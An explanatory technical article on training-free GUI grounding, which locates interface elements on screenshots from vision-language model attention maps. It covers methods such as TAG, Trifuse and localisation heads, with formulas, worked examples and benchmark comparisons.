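# Training-free localisation of interface elements from vision-language model attention maps

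## Which attention is read, and what counts as a correct click?

When a software agent that operates a computer or phone through its screen decides to open the settings, it still needs a point to click. GUI (graphical user interface) grounding is the task of finding the place on a screenshot that an instruction refers to. Earlier systems often found it from structured data, such as the HTML of a web page. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SeeClick*, point out that desktop and iOS applications often do not expose such data, and that it omits layout and icons. Much recent work therefore finds the place from the screenshot alone, using a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images.

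Researchers usually fine-tune vision-language models for grounding on large numbers of labelled screenshots. A smaller group of methods leaves the model unchanged. They measure how strongly its text tokens attend to each part of the screenshot and click where that attention peaks. *Attention-driven GUI Grounding* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to do this for interfaces, with a method called tuning-free attention-driven grounding (TAG). *Trifuse* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the attention with text recognition and icon captions.

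### The task and the scoring rule

One of Cheng and colleagues' examples is a smartphone screenshot with the instruction "View the new album of Jony J". The right answer is a click at (0.49, 0.40), a point 49% of the way across the screen and 40% of the way down. On a screen 1,000 pixels wide and 2,000 pixels tall, that is pixel (490, 800). If the labelled box around the album runs from 350 to 650 horizontally and from 700 to 900 vertically, the click lands inside it and counts as correct. A click at (490, 905), 5 pixels below the box, counts as a miss, and so does a click in the far corner of the screen.

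Click accuracy is the share of test items in which the predicted point falls inside the target's labelled box. For $n$ items with predicted points $(x_i, y_i)$ and boxes $B_i$,

$$\text{click accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[(x_i, y_i) \in B_i\right],$$

where the bracket is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. If a model answers with a box, evaluators take the box's centre. Some papers, Ma and colleagues' among them, call the same measure element accuracy.

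The rule gives no partial credit and doesn't depend on how the point was produced, so a scattered attention map whose strongest region happens to lie on a large button scores as well as a sharp one. *OS-ATLAS* (2024) uses a different rule for agent tasks, where a labelled box is not always available. It accepts any click within 14% of the screen's width from the reference point, which on a crowded screen could be several buttons away.

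### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model works on a sequence of vectors called tokens. In text, a token stands for a word or a piece of one. A vision encoder cuts an image into small squares called patches and computes a vector for each. The vision-language model then compresses these vectors into visual tokens, which enter the language model alongside the text tokens.

Qwen2.5-VL, the model family behind Trifuse, divides images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the model joins each group of four adjacent patches and passes them through a small neural network, so that one visual token represents a square of 28 by 28 pixels. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot at close to full size becomes about 2,700 visual tokens. An attention map over these tokens has only one value per square, which is coarse for small icons.

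TAG's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, compresses images much more heavily. *MiniCPM-V* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cuts a large image into slices, adds a copy of the whole image as one more slice, and encodes each slice as 1,024 vectors. A compression layer then reduces each slice to 96 visual tokens, so ten slices shrink from 10,240 vectors to 960. Each token can draw on any part of its slice instead of corresponding to one square on a grid, so a method that locates elements has to trace the tokens back to the patches.

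The visual tokens usually come before the instruction. The language model processes the whole sequence in a single pass, called prefill, and then generates its answer one token at a time. These models are causal, so each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The instruction tokens can therefore attend to the screenshot, but not the reverse. Any link between the two must appear at the text tokens, so the methods read attention from there.

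### What one row of the matrix means

Tokens draw on one another through attention. Each attention layer holds several attention heads, units that each compute their own attention weights. A head uses learned matrices to turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. With the queries stacked in a matrix $Q$ and the keys in a matrix $K$, the weights are

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right).$$

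Here $d$ is the dimension of each query or key vector, and $M$ is the causal mask, which papers often leave out of the formula. *GUI-AIMA* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2025) includes it, with a value of zero for permitted pairs of tokens and minus infinity for pairs in which a token would attend to a later one. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of tokens. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps high-dimensional vectors from producing extreme scores, and the softmax turns each row into non-negative weights that sum to 1.

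Each row of a head's attention matrix contains one token's weights for itself and all earlier tokens. The head uses these weights to sum the tokens' value vectors. The attention map for the word "album" shows only the weights in its row for visual tokens, each placed at that token's position on the screen.

For example, if "album" could attend to only four visual tokens, with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 after the division, the softmax would produce a peak at the first token, with weights of about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. In a real row, the visual entries sum to less than 1 because text tokens also receive some of the weight. The row shows how much weight a head gave each position, but not what that position's vector contained or whether the final answer depended on it.

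There are many attention rows to choose from. The language model in MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 has 1,024 heads, and each yields a different map for each word. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL has 576 heads, going by the Qwen Team's figures of 36 layers with 16 heads each. (Ma and colleagues give 32 layers, which is the depth of the vision encoder in the Qwen Team's table.) Much of the difference between methods is in which words and heads they keep.

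Reading the rows also requires access to the model's internals, so the method can't be used with a commercial service that returns only text. Even with an open model, fast implementations such as FlashAttention never store the full attention matrix. Zhou and colleagues use the fast version for the ordinary computation and explicitly calculate only the rows they need.

Some newer models have fewer rows of attention weights to read. In MiniCPM-V-4.6, which *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes, only 6 of the language model's 24 layers use softmax attention. The other 18 update a running state token by token and produce no row of weights to map onto the screen.

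### Two things called cross-attention

People often use "cross-attention" for any attention between text and image. Strictly, it means a layer whose queries come from one set of vectors and whose keys and values come from another. Self-attention takes all three from the same sequence. Since Qwen2.5-VL puts visual and text tokens into one sequence, the weights from "album" to the screenshot are self-attention weights and form one block of a larger matrix. The same is true of most current models, and of the weights in TAG that link words to the image.

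MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 also has a true cross-attention layer, the compression layer. Its queries are a fixed set of learned vectors, and its keys come from the patches. Xu and colleagues call the results visual query tokens, which is confusing because "query" already means both the user's instruction and the $Q$ in the formula. The instruction is not an input to this layer, so the layer's weights don't depend on what the user asked for. They show which patches went into which visual token, and TAG uses them to map the language model's self-attention back to the image.

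The extra step is specific to this design. MiniCPM-V-4.6 instead merges each group of sixteen neighbouring patches into one visual token, and the tokens keep their positions on a grid.

### Three ways to get a click

Most grounding models write the location as ordinary text, such as SeeClick's "click (0.49, 0.40)". *Qwen2-VL* (2024) scales coordinates to a range from 0 to 1,000, whereas Qwen2.5-VL uses actual pixel positions. *GUI-Actor* (2025) objects to written coordinates because nothing in the design ties the digits to a region of the image, training on a single point penalises other points on the same button, and the model has to produce fine-grained numbers from coarse patches.

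Its own method adds a trained attention module, with about 100 million parameters in the 7-billion-parameter version. The model generates a special token in place of the coordinates, and the module computes attention from that token to the visual tokens. Training on about a million screenshots concentrates this attention on the patches that overlap the labelled box. Zhou and colleagues also add a special token, but no new module. They use about 101,000 screenshots to train the model's existing attention heads to locate the target. Both maps result from supervised training, so their accuracy reveals little about what the model's attention contained before that training.

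TAG and Trifuse take the third route and change no weights. They run an existing model on the screenshot and instruction, select attention rows from some of its heads, combine them into a map, and convert the map into a point by a fixed rule. Nobody trained those heads to mark the click target in a map, so if the point is right, the location was in some sense already in the model's attention. This makes the method interesting beyond the labelling costs it saves.

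### What "training-free" leaves out and lets in

Ma and colleagues define "training-free" as involving no task-specific fine-tuning on GUI grounding datasets, with any helper models used off the shelf. This definition is broader than a newcomer might think, since it allows helper models that have already been trained.

A method can count as training-free however much its model was previously trained on related tasks, including locating objects and working with screenshots. The training data for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 included text recognition and about 570,000 examples from RefCOCO, a dataset for locating described objects in photographs. Xu and colleagues note that the model had also learned to output points and boxes. Qwen2-VL was trained on box coordinates and interface operations, and the Qwen Team lists points, boxes and data from agents interacting with software among the training data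 for Qwen2.5-VL.

Trifuse relies on separately trained helper models: PaddleOCR to read text, OmniParser to find and caption icons, and a text-embedding model to compare the results with the instruction. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, count OmniParser among the systems that owe their abilities mainly to matched text and screenshots from web pages. Knowledge of labelled interfaces can therefore enter Trifuse through OmniParser.

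Xu and colleagues compared accuracy across different numbers of heads and different thresholds, then used the best values, 10 heads and a threshold of 0.5, in all their experiments. Ma and colleagues chose one text token and six heads in a similar way, and they concede that Trifuse is sensitive to its many settings. Such comparisons need labelled boxes from data much like the test data. The methods are therefore not strictly label-free, although tuning a few settings can fit the labels far less closely than training billions of weights can.

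The term also covers methods that use attention for purposes other than choosing where to click. For example, ZoomUI, the system in *Zoom to Essence* (2026), refines the instruction and uses attention to guide the model's visual focus.

### The four benchmarks

ScreenSpot, which Cheng and colleagues released with SeeClick, has 1,272 items on more than 600 screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites. Each target is either text or an icon/widget. About 55% are text, judging by the averages that Ma and colleagues report.

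*OS-ATLAS* corrected ScreenSpot to produce ScreenSpot-v2, changing 144 items that had problems such as ambiguous instructions or wrong boxes. The new version has the same total number of items, the same kinds of screen, and nearly the same proportion of text to icons.

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) has 1,581 items, each with its own high-resolution full-screen capture, from three operating systems and 23 applications such as AutoCAD and Photoshop. Text targets make up 62.6% of the items, and a target counts as an icon only if it has no text label.

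OSWorld-G, by Xie and colleagues, has 564 items on desktop screenshots at ordinary resolutions (720p and 1080p), taken from earlier agents' runs in OSWorld, a test environment for computer use. It tags items by the abilities they require, including text matching (268 items) and element recognition (337), rather than splitting them into text and icons. An item can have more than one tag.

These differences limit comparison across benchmarks. "Icon" is a stricter category in ScreenSpot-Pro than in ScreenSpot, so the two icon scores are not strictly equivalent. Item counts also vary slightly between papers. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives 1,269 for ScreenSpot-v2 and 1,555 for ScreenSpot-Pro. In 54 of OSWorld-G's items, the target is not on the screen, so the correct response is to refuse. Trifuse cannot get those items right because it always returns a point.

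## How does tuning-free attention-driven grounding turn attention into a click?

TAG uses MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5's short description of the element to click and the attention weights from that description to the screenshot. Xu and colleagues then use a fixed calculation to pool the attention over a few heads, trace it through the compression layer to the image patches, and click the centre of the strongest region.

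### Naming the target first

Instructions often don't name the target element. In one ScreenSpot item, the instruction is "take a photo as input", and the correct element to click is the Camera button. TAG therefore starts by prompting the model to identify the element. The prompt includes the instruction and requests JSON, a structured text format, with entries for the type of action and the content or description of the element that would carry it out. For an icon without text, the prompt requests at most three keywords. The model outputs "tap" and "Camera" for the photo instruction, and "smilie icon" for a misspelt instruction to send a smiling heart emoji.

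TAG then uses the attention from "Camera" and ignores the attention from "take a photo as input". Only one of the instruction's five words, "photo", relates to a camera. Each word has its own attention map, so averaging them mixes the useful map with others that have little to do with the button. "Camera" also matches what is on the screen. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 had substantial training in text recognition, so its attention from a written word to the same word in an image is probably better developed than its attention from "photo" to a camera button.

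Word order also matters, because in a causal model the token for "take" cannot attend to "photo", which comes later. The description follows the whole instruction, so its tokens can attend to all of it and to the screenshot.

The problem is worse for agents. Mind2Web, a dataset of multi-step website tasks, gives one overall goal for a series of screens. Xu and colleagues note that such a goal can fail to match the interface as it changes. For these tasks, the prompt also lists the four most recent correct actions so the model can name the element needed at the current step.

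A language model computes the attention row for "Camera" when it processes that word as input, which happens after it has generated the word. The row therefore shows where attention goes once the name is in the text, and this may differ from the attention that led to the choice of name. The map is used only to locate the element the model has already named, so if the model had output "Gallery" instead, even a perfect map for that word would have produced a miss.

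Later work on other models gives some support for reading attention this late. ZoomUI, the system in *Zoom to Essence*, uses attention from the point where the model generates the target's coordinates. In one example from the paper, this attention fell on the region containing the target, while prefill attention fell on an irrelevant area in the upper left. Prefill attention also gave lower accuracy on the MMBench-GUI benchmark. These results support TAG's choice only indirectly, because the experiment used coordinate tokens instead of descriptions.

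*What Happens Before Decoding?* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It concludes that vision-language models finish selecting the target during prefill, and that generation only refines the coordinates within the selected region. Both findings can be true, because the tokens' vectors may already encode the choice of target at the end of prefill without producing a clear peak in the attention map that a given method reads.

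When Xu and colleagues tested TAG on locating text on web pages, they put the exact on-screen text in the prompt and used the attention from those words instead of asking for a description. Zhou and colleagues describe TAG as pooling attention from all the words of the query, which fits this test but not the ScreenSpot experiments.

### Keeping ten heads for each token

Suppose the description has $T$ tokens, $\mathcal{T}_1$ to $\mathcal{T}_T$. "Camera" may be a single token, while a longer label has several. The language model has $N = 1{,}024$ attention heads and receives the screenshot as $Q$ visual tokens. (Here $Q$ is a number, not the query matrix in the attention formula.) Let $A'_{\text{llm}}[k, j, q]$ be the attention weight in head $k$ from description token $\mathcal{T}_j$ to visual token $q$.

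Most of these heads are of little use for finding anything. Xu and colleagues show this with a search field containing the text "Search artists, albums and more". When they averaged all 1,024 heads, the click landed on the search icon instead of in the field. They then mapped each head separately, and for every word they checked, some heads pointed outside the correct box. Heads that gave more attention to the image as a whole were more likely to point inside the correct box.

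They turned this observation into a score for each head and token:

$$\tilde{A}^{k}_{\mathcal{T}_j} = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} A'_{\text{llm}}[k, j, q].$$

The paper calls this an average, but the formula is a sum. The ranking is the same either way, because $Q$ is the same for every head. A token's attention weights add up to 1 over everything it can attend to, so the score is the fraction of its attention that goes to the image instead of text.

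For each description token, TAG keeps the $K = 10$ heads with the highest scores. The selection is separate for each token because the rankings differ: a head that works well for "artists" may be useless for "albums". TAG then pools the chosen heads into one row of attention over the visual tokens:

$$\bar{A}_{\text{llm}}(\mathcal{T}_j) = \frac{\alpha_{1,j}\, A'_{\text{llm}}[1, j, :] + \dots + \alpha_{N,j}\, A'_{\text{llm}}[N, j, :]}{N}.$$

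The colon stands for all visual tokens, so the result is a list of $Q$ numbers. The weight $\alpha_{k,j}$ is 1 if head $k$ is among the ten chosen for token $\mathcal{T}_j$ and 0 otherwise. Dividing by 10 would be more natural than dividing by 1,024, but the choice only scales every value by the same factor and doesn't affect the click.

The score measures how much attention goes to the image, regardless of where in the image it goes. A head that spreads 80% of a token's attention evenly over the screenshot outranks a head that puts 30% on the right button. It also has more influence once selected, because the pooling adds the raw weights. This selection rule works only to the extent that heads attending strongly to the image also tend to attend to the right place, and Xu and colleagues offer no theoretical reason why they should. Ma and colleagues describe the selection as heuristic, and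 instead rank heads by how concentrated their attention is.

### From visual tokens back to patches

The pooled row covers visual tokens, not places on the screen. TAG gets from one to the other with the compression layer's cross-attention weights. Xu and colleagues average these weights over the layer's heads to get a matrix $A_{\text{cross}}$, with one row for each of the $Q$ visual tokens and one column for each of the $H \times W$ patches. Here $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width in patches. Multiplying the pooled row by this matrix gives a value for every patch:

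$$R_j = \bar{A}_{\text{llm}}(\mathcal{T}_j) \times A_{\text{cross}}.$$

The method divides each visual token's attention among the patches it came from, in proportion to their contributions. If a visual token received an attention of 0.06 and drew 70% of its weight from one patch, that patch gets 0.042 from it. The total attention stays the same because each row of $A_{\text{cross}}$ sums to 1.

The final map $\bar{R}$ is the average over the description tokens:

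$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{j=1}^{T} R_j.$$

TAG doesn't rescale the maps before averaging them, so a token that gives more attention to the image counts for more.

The multiplication assumes that a word attends to a visual token because of all the patches the token draws on, in proportion to their weights, which can be false. Suppose a visual token draws half its weight from a "Camera" label and half from a "Gallery" label beside it. The word "Camera" may attend to this token only because of the first label, but the calculation gives both labels equal weight. The map can then separate them only through other visual tokens. Each slice of the image has 1,024 patches but only 96 visual tokens, and the map within a slice can only be a weighted sum of those tokens' 96 patterns. If none of the patterns singles out a small element, no choice of heads can produce a sharp peak there.

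The equations also simplify how the model handles a large screenshot by treating it as one grid. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 actually compresses each slice of the image separately and adds a copy of the whole image, so a visual token from one slice has no weights for the patches of another. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they join the slices' maps or what they do with the attention to the extra copy, so anyone rebuilding the method from the paper would have to decide both.

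### A small example

Take a model with only four heads, three visual tokens and four patches, and keep two heads instead of ten. The description's first token attends to the visual tokens as follows:

| Head | Visual token 1 | Visual token 2 | Visual token 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

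Heads A and B have the highest scores. Adding their rows and dividing by four, the total number of heads, gives a pooled row of (0.06, 0.03, 0.01). Keeping all four heads would have given about (0.063, 0.038, 0.033), making the third visual token far more prominent.

Now suppose that the compression layer built the visual tokens from the patches with these weights:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
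|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual token 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Visual token 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Visual token 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The value for patch 2 is

$$0.06 \times 0.70 + 0.03 \times 0.50 + 0.01 \times 0.25 = 0.0595.$$

The same calculation for all four patches gives (0.0145, 0.0595, 0.0145, 0.0115), so patch 2 clearly has the highest value. The values add up to 0.10, as the pooled row did. Visual token 3 draws equally on every patch, so it raises all four values by the same amount and gives no information about the location.

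If the description has a second token with the map (0.0105, 0.0305, 0.0355, 0.0035), which peaks at patch 3, the average of the two maps is (0.0125, 0.0450, 0.0250, 0.0075). Patch 2 still has the highest value, but patch 3 now has more than half that value, which affects the click.

### From the map to a point

TAG next discards every patch whose value is below a threshold $\delta$ of 0.5. The paper's text leaves out a step here. With ten heads selected and a division by 1,024, the values in a pooled row add up to at most 10/1,024, or about 0.01, so no patch could reach 0.5. The paper's diagram of the method shows the missing step as "max-norm", next to the threshold. This most likely means that TAG first divides the map by its largest value, so that the strongest patch becomes 1 and the threshold keeps every patch at least half as strong.

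In the example, dividing by 0.0450 gives about (0.28, 1.00, 0.56, 0.17), and patches 2 and 3 remain. If the four patches lie side by side and each is 14 pixels wide, the remaining region runs from pixel 14 to pixel 42. Its centre is at pixel 28, on the border between the two patches. With the first token alone, only patch 2 would have remained, and the click would have been at pixel 21.

A real map can have several separate regions above the threshold. TAG gives each pixel the value of its patch, groups adjacent pixels above the threshold into regions, and chooses the region with the highest average value. It then clicks the centre of that region. Attention to a text label may cover a whole row of patches, so this puts the click near the middle of the words.

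Because the method uses each region's average, the strongest patch doesn't always decide the click. Suppose one region has ten patches, one at 1.0 and nine at 0.6, for an average of 0.64. A stray patch at 0.7 elsewhere on the screen would beat it. The centre can also fall outside the region if the region is curved or L-shaped.

Scaling by the maximum also discards the original strength of the attention, so a map with one sharp peak and a map that is weak everywhere both have a top value of 1. In a nearly flat map, almost every patch would survive the threshold, and the click would fall near the middle of the screen. TAG has no rule for declining to click in this case.

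### What each part contributes

Xu and colleagues tested the parts of TAG separately on the mobile and desktop items of ScreenSpot. The table's first row shows the base model writing a box as text. The second uses attention with neither selection step, so it presumably pools attention for the instruction's own words over all heads. The figures are click accuracy in percent.

| Method | Mobile text | Mobile icon | Desktop text | Desktop icon |
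|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written box | 40.3 | 14.0 | 62.4 | 12.1 |
| Attention only | 71.8 | 27.1 | 73.2 | 20.0 |
| Attention + description tokens | 86.4 | 28.4 | 77.3 | 24.3 |
| Attention + head selection | 80.9 | 27.5 | 78.8 | 25.0 |
| Full TAG | 88.3 | 29.3 | 82.5 | 28.6 |

Replacing the written box with even this crude form of attention produces the largest single gain on mobile text, 31.5 points. This does not show that attention is generally better than written coordinates, since part of the gap may reflect how poorly this model writes boxes for tall, narrow images.

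The description tokens add another 14.6 points on mobile text. Head selection adds 9.1 points without them but only 1.9 points with them, for a combined gain of 16.5, so the two seem to solve some of the same problem. Irrelevant words and irrelevant heads both put attention in the wrong places, and removing either leaves a cleaner map.

On desktop text, the overlap is small. The description tokens alone add 4.1 points, head selection alone adds 5.6, and the two together add 9.3. Xu and colleagues don't explain why the two platforms differ.

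Neither kind of selection improves accuracy much on mobile icons, and using both raises it only from 27.1% to 29.3%, a few more correct clicks. Desktop icons improve more, from 20.0% to 28.6%, but the sample is small. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 140 items. If that is the size, the gain is 12 items, and the results of adding only description tokens and adding only head selection differ by one item.

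These results show that the selection steps help with text, but they don't show why descriptions help. Asking for a description changes which words supply the attention, and also lets the model work out what the instruction means before locating anything. A useful control would have been to let the model write the description, then use the attention from the original instruction placed after it. The ablation also leaves out ScreenSpot's web items, which are about a third of the benchmark.

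### Where the settings came from

In the tests used to choose $K$ and $\delta$, accuracy was higher with 10 heads per token than with 1 or all 1,024. One head evidently misses too much, and using all of them adds noise that obscures the useful ones. Accuracy peaked at a threshold of 0.5. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor results at 0.3 and below to the many moderately attended regions that stay in the map. Accuracy also fell above 0.5. As the threshold approaches 1, only the strongest patch remains, so this decline suggests that a whole region is a better guide than the strongest patch alone.

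The paper doesn't name a separate dataset for these tests. It reports that $K = 10$ was best "for both aspect ratios", which suggests the tests used OCG (optical character grounding), the text-locating test that Xu and colleagues built, because they divide that one by aspect ratio. To build it, they took homepage screenshots from 104 websites in Mind2Web's test set and used a commercial text-recognition service from Microsoft to find the text and its boxes. They then cropped the screenshots to ten shapes, from tall (1:4) to wide (4:1). Their supplement gives between 1,030 and 3,797 text items for each shape.

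If the settings came from OCG, TAG's score on OCG is slightly inflated, because the same items were used for tuning and testing. The effect is probably small, since there were only two numbers to choose. ScreenSpot would be a fairer test, because the settings came from different screenshots. The Mind2Web agent test is somewhere in between, because its tasks are different but come from the same collection of websites.

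OCG also contains no icons. Ten heads and a threshold of one half may work better for words, which usually span a row of patches, than for icons, which may cover only a few. Xu and colleagues did not report testing these settings separately on icons.

### Running cost

TAG runs at about the same speed as the model it is built on. Xu and colleagues found that TAG averaged 1.04 seconds per item on ScreenSpot's desktop items, against 1.10 for the base model, both on one NVIDIA RTX 4090. Selecting attention heads and multiplying matrices adds a little computation, but TAG saves time by not generating bounding-box coordinates.

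TAG's small speed advantage depends on the comparison. The base model's prompt asked for a box as well as the action and description, so the model had to generate everything that TAG did and more. A prompt that asked only for the box might well have been faster than TAG. The measurement does establish that reading the attention adds very little time in this model.

That is partly because the model generates its description one token at a time. At each step it needs only the new token's attention, which is one row per head. For a sequence of about 1,100 tokens, the rows from all 1,024 heads contain 1.1 million numbers, or roughly 2 megabytes at two bytes each. The complete attention matrices would take about 2.5 gigabytes.

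The difference is greater in models that compress images less. Zhou and colleagues measured it on OSWorld-G screenshots for GUI-AIMA, their trained grounder based on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Computing the full attention matrices took 4.5 seconds per item and up to 24.8 gigabytes of memory. Using fast attention for the ordinary computation and explicitly calculating only the necessary rows reduced these to 0.78 seconds and 10.7 gigabytes. Generating the same output without recomputing any attention took 0.72 seconds and 8.4 gigabytes. A version of TAG for such a model would therefore need a similar approach to keep time and memory use as low as in the original.

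## Which words and which attention heads carry the location?

Averaging the attention of every head gives a nearly useless map in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Ma and colleagues tested this with Trifuse's attention map, without its text recognition and icon captions. They varied the heads while reading one token of the instruction, then varied the tokens while keeping six selected heads. The figures are click accuracy in percent.

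| Instruction tokens | Heads | ScreenSpot text | ScreenSpot icons | ScreenSpot overall | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-matching token | All | 13.2 | 6.6 | 10.2 | 3.6 |
| Best-matching token | Layers 16 to 32 | 18.4 | 10.8 | 14.9 | 6.2 |
| All tokens | Six selected | 50.9 | 32.3 | 42.5 | 5.8 |
| Last token | Six selected | 61.6 | 44.2 | 53.7 | 7.3 |
| Best-matching token | Six selected | 66.5 | 48.7 | 58.5 | 8.0 |

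Averaging all the heads can hide the few that locate the target. Suppose six of the model's 576 heads each give the target patch a weight of 0.2, and the other 570 each give 0.01 to the same irrelevant patch in a corner. The target's total is 1.2 and the corner's is 5.7, so the click goes to the corner. If the other heads favoured random patches, their errors would mostly cancel out. An accuracy of 10.2% suggests that many of them favour the same wrong patches.

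Averaging only the later layers helps little, because heads within a layer differ widely. Ma and colleagues plotted the attention maps of all 16 heads in layer 23 for one ScreenSpot item. Only a few maps peaked at the target, while most were diffuse or peaked elsewhere.

Averaging reduced accuracy far less in TAG's model. With no selection of words or heads, TAG still got 71.8% of mobile text targets right, compared with 18.7% for Trifuse's all-head version. This may be partly because Trifuse takes the single strongest patch, so one stray patch can make the prediction wrong, whereas TAG takes the centre of a whole region. The models also differ, and neither paper separates the effects of these two differences.

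On ScreenSpot-Pro, even the best combination reaches only 8.0%. Better selection of words and heads does little for small targets on very large screens.

### Measuring concentration

Ma and colleagues choose heads by spatial entropy, which measures how far an attention map is scattered over separate regions. They group adjacent patches that receive attention into connected regions and add up the attention in each. If region $r$ holds a share $R_r$ of the total, the entropy is

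$$H = -\sum_r R_r \ln R_r.$$

A map with a single region has an entropy of 0. If two regions hold 0.9 and 0.1 of the attention, the entropy is $-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1)$, or about 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An even split between two regions gives 0.69, and three equal regions give 1.10. Trifuse keeps the six heads with the lowest entropy.

Low entropy shows that a head's attention is concentrated, but it can be concentrated in the wrong place. A head that puts all its image attention on the wrong icon gets the best possible score, 0. A head that splits its attention equally between two "Save" buttons, one of which is the target, is more useful but scores 0.69 and ranks lower.

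The formula also needs a cut-off for which patches count, but Ma and colleagues don't give one. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so without a cut-off all the patches would join into one region covering the whole screen, and every head would have an entropy of 0.

### Three heads for photographs

The idea of selecting heads this way comes from work on photographs. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, looked for heads whose attention consistently falls on the object a phrase describes, and called these localisation heads.

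They read attention from the last token of the text, which in one example is just the full stop after "the pizza mouth". Their reasoning was that in a causal model this token can draw on the whole phrase. They then ran each model on 1,000 random image-text pairs from the training set of RefCOCO, the dataset of described objects in photographs, and selected heads in two steps:

1. They averaged each head's total attention to the image over the 1,000 pairs and kept the heads above a threshold. They set the threshold at the sharpest bend in the sorted values, which was 0.24 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Most heads fell below it.
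2. For each pair, they found the ten remaining heads with the lowest spatial entropy. They then counted how often each head was among the ten, and called this its selection frequency.

Their version of spatial entropy keeps patches with above-average attention and uses each region's area instead of its share of the attention. If two regions have ten patches each but hold 0.9 and 0.1 of the attention, the entropy is 0.69 in this version and 0.33 in Trifuse's.

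A few heads came up repeatedly. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, heads 24 and 13 of layer 14 ranked first and second. The top three stayed the same when Kang and colleagues changed the threshold or the number of heads they counted per image.

None of this required labelled objects, but they used labels to check whether the frequently selected heads also located the object correctly. They turned each head's map into a mask and measured its overlap with the object's true outline, dividing the area the two shared by the total area covered by either. Among heads selected at least 1% of the time, those selected more often tended to have greater overlap, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

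This check is essential because a head that always attended to the same corner would also have low entropy on every image, so the selection rule could rank it near the top. The correlation shows that the most frequently selected heads mostly don't do this, at least on RefCOCO.

To locate an object, Kang and colleagues smooth the maps from the top three heads, add them, keep the above-average patches and draw a box around the largest region. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the labelled box is at least 0.5. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes for the largest LLaVA model and other systems on the validation sets of RefCOCO and two related datasets.

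| Model | Trained to locate objects? | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundVLP | No | 65.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, three heads | No | 87.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Shikra-13B | Yes | 87.8 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| Ferret-13B | Yes | 89.5 | 82.8 | 85.8 |
| CogVLM-17B | Yes | 92.8 | 88.7 | 89.8 |

GroundVLP was the best earlier training-free method in the comparison. Shikra and Ferret are the closest trained counterparts because they share LLaVA-1.5's base language model. Three attention maps from the untuned LLaVA-1.5 score within about two points of both on all three datasets, and beat Shikra on RefCOCOg. CogVLM scores much higher. Smaller models scored lower, with the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-VL reaching 73.2% on RefCOCO.

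The heads also worked for less direct descriptions. ReasonSeg tests how well models outline objects from descriptions that can require reasoning, such as "the container used for drinking, located next to the plate". Kang and colleagues passed their box to SAM, a separately trained segmentation model, which drew the outline. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 49.9 on the test set, against 50.8 for LISA-13B, a model fine-tuned for segmentation.

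When Kang and colleagues used the maps to outline objects in RefCOCO, three heads worked better than one or five. The average score over ten models was 64.5 with one head, 67.1 with three and 58.9 with five. Adding a poor map to a few good ones can evidently lower the score a lot, which fits the collapse that Ma and colleagues saw when they averaged all 576 heads.

As with interfaces, "untuned" needs qualifying here, because Kang and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned about location from box coordinates in earlier training. Photographs are also an easier test in one respect, since the described object often covers a large part of the image, while the target on a screenshot may cover only one or two patches.

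A precise map can also cover more than one object. For the phrase "third from right" in a photograph of bananas, one localisation head attended to both the third and the fourth banana. On a toolbar, the same mistake could put the click on the border between two icons.

### Total attention, concentration or both

The four methods differ both in the token they read and in how they score a head.

| Method | Token used to choose heads | Score for a head | When the choice is made |
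|---|---|---|---|
| TAG | Each token of the model's own description | Total attention to the image | For each token of each input |
| Localisation heads | Last token of the text | Enough attention to the image, then low spatial entropy | Once per model |
| Trifuse | Instruction token most similar to the image | Low spatial entropy | For each input |
| GUI-AIMA | Instruction token most similar to the image | Total attention to the image | For each input, as weights on all heads |

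TAG therefore uses only the first of Kang and colleagues' two criteria, total attention, and Trifuse uses only the second, low entropy. Neither was enough alone when Kang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on the photographs in RefCOCO, selecting heads separately for each image. Total attention gave 23.7% correct boxes and low entropy gave 29.8%, but using both gave 67.4%.

Total attention does not show where in the image a head attends. Spatial entropy depends only on how attention is distributed across the image, so a head can score well by concentrating a tiny amount of attention in one place.

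Trifuse partly makes up for this when it combines the heads. For a single token, the map is

$$a = \sum_{k} w_k\, a_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k}}{\sum_m e^{-H_m}},$$

where $a_k$ is the attention map of selected head $k$ and $H_k$ is its spatial entropy. The weights depend on entropy, but the maps keep their original strength.

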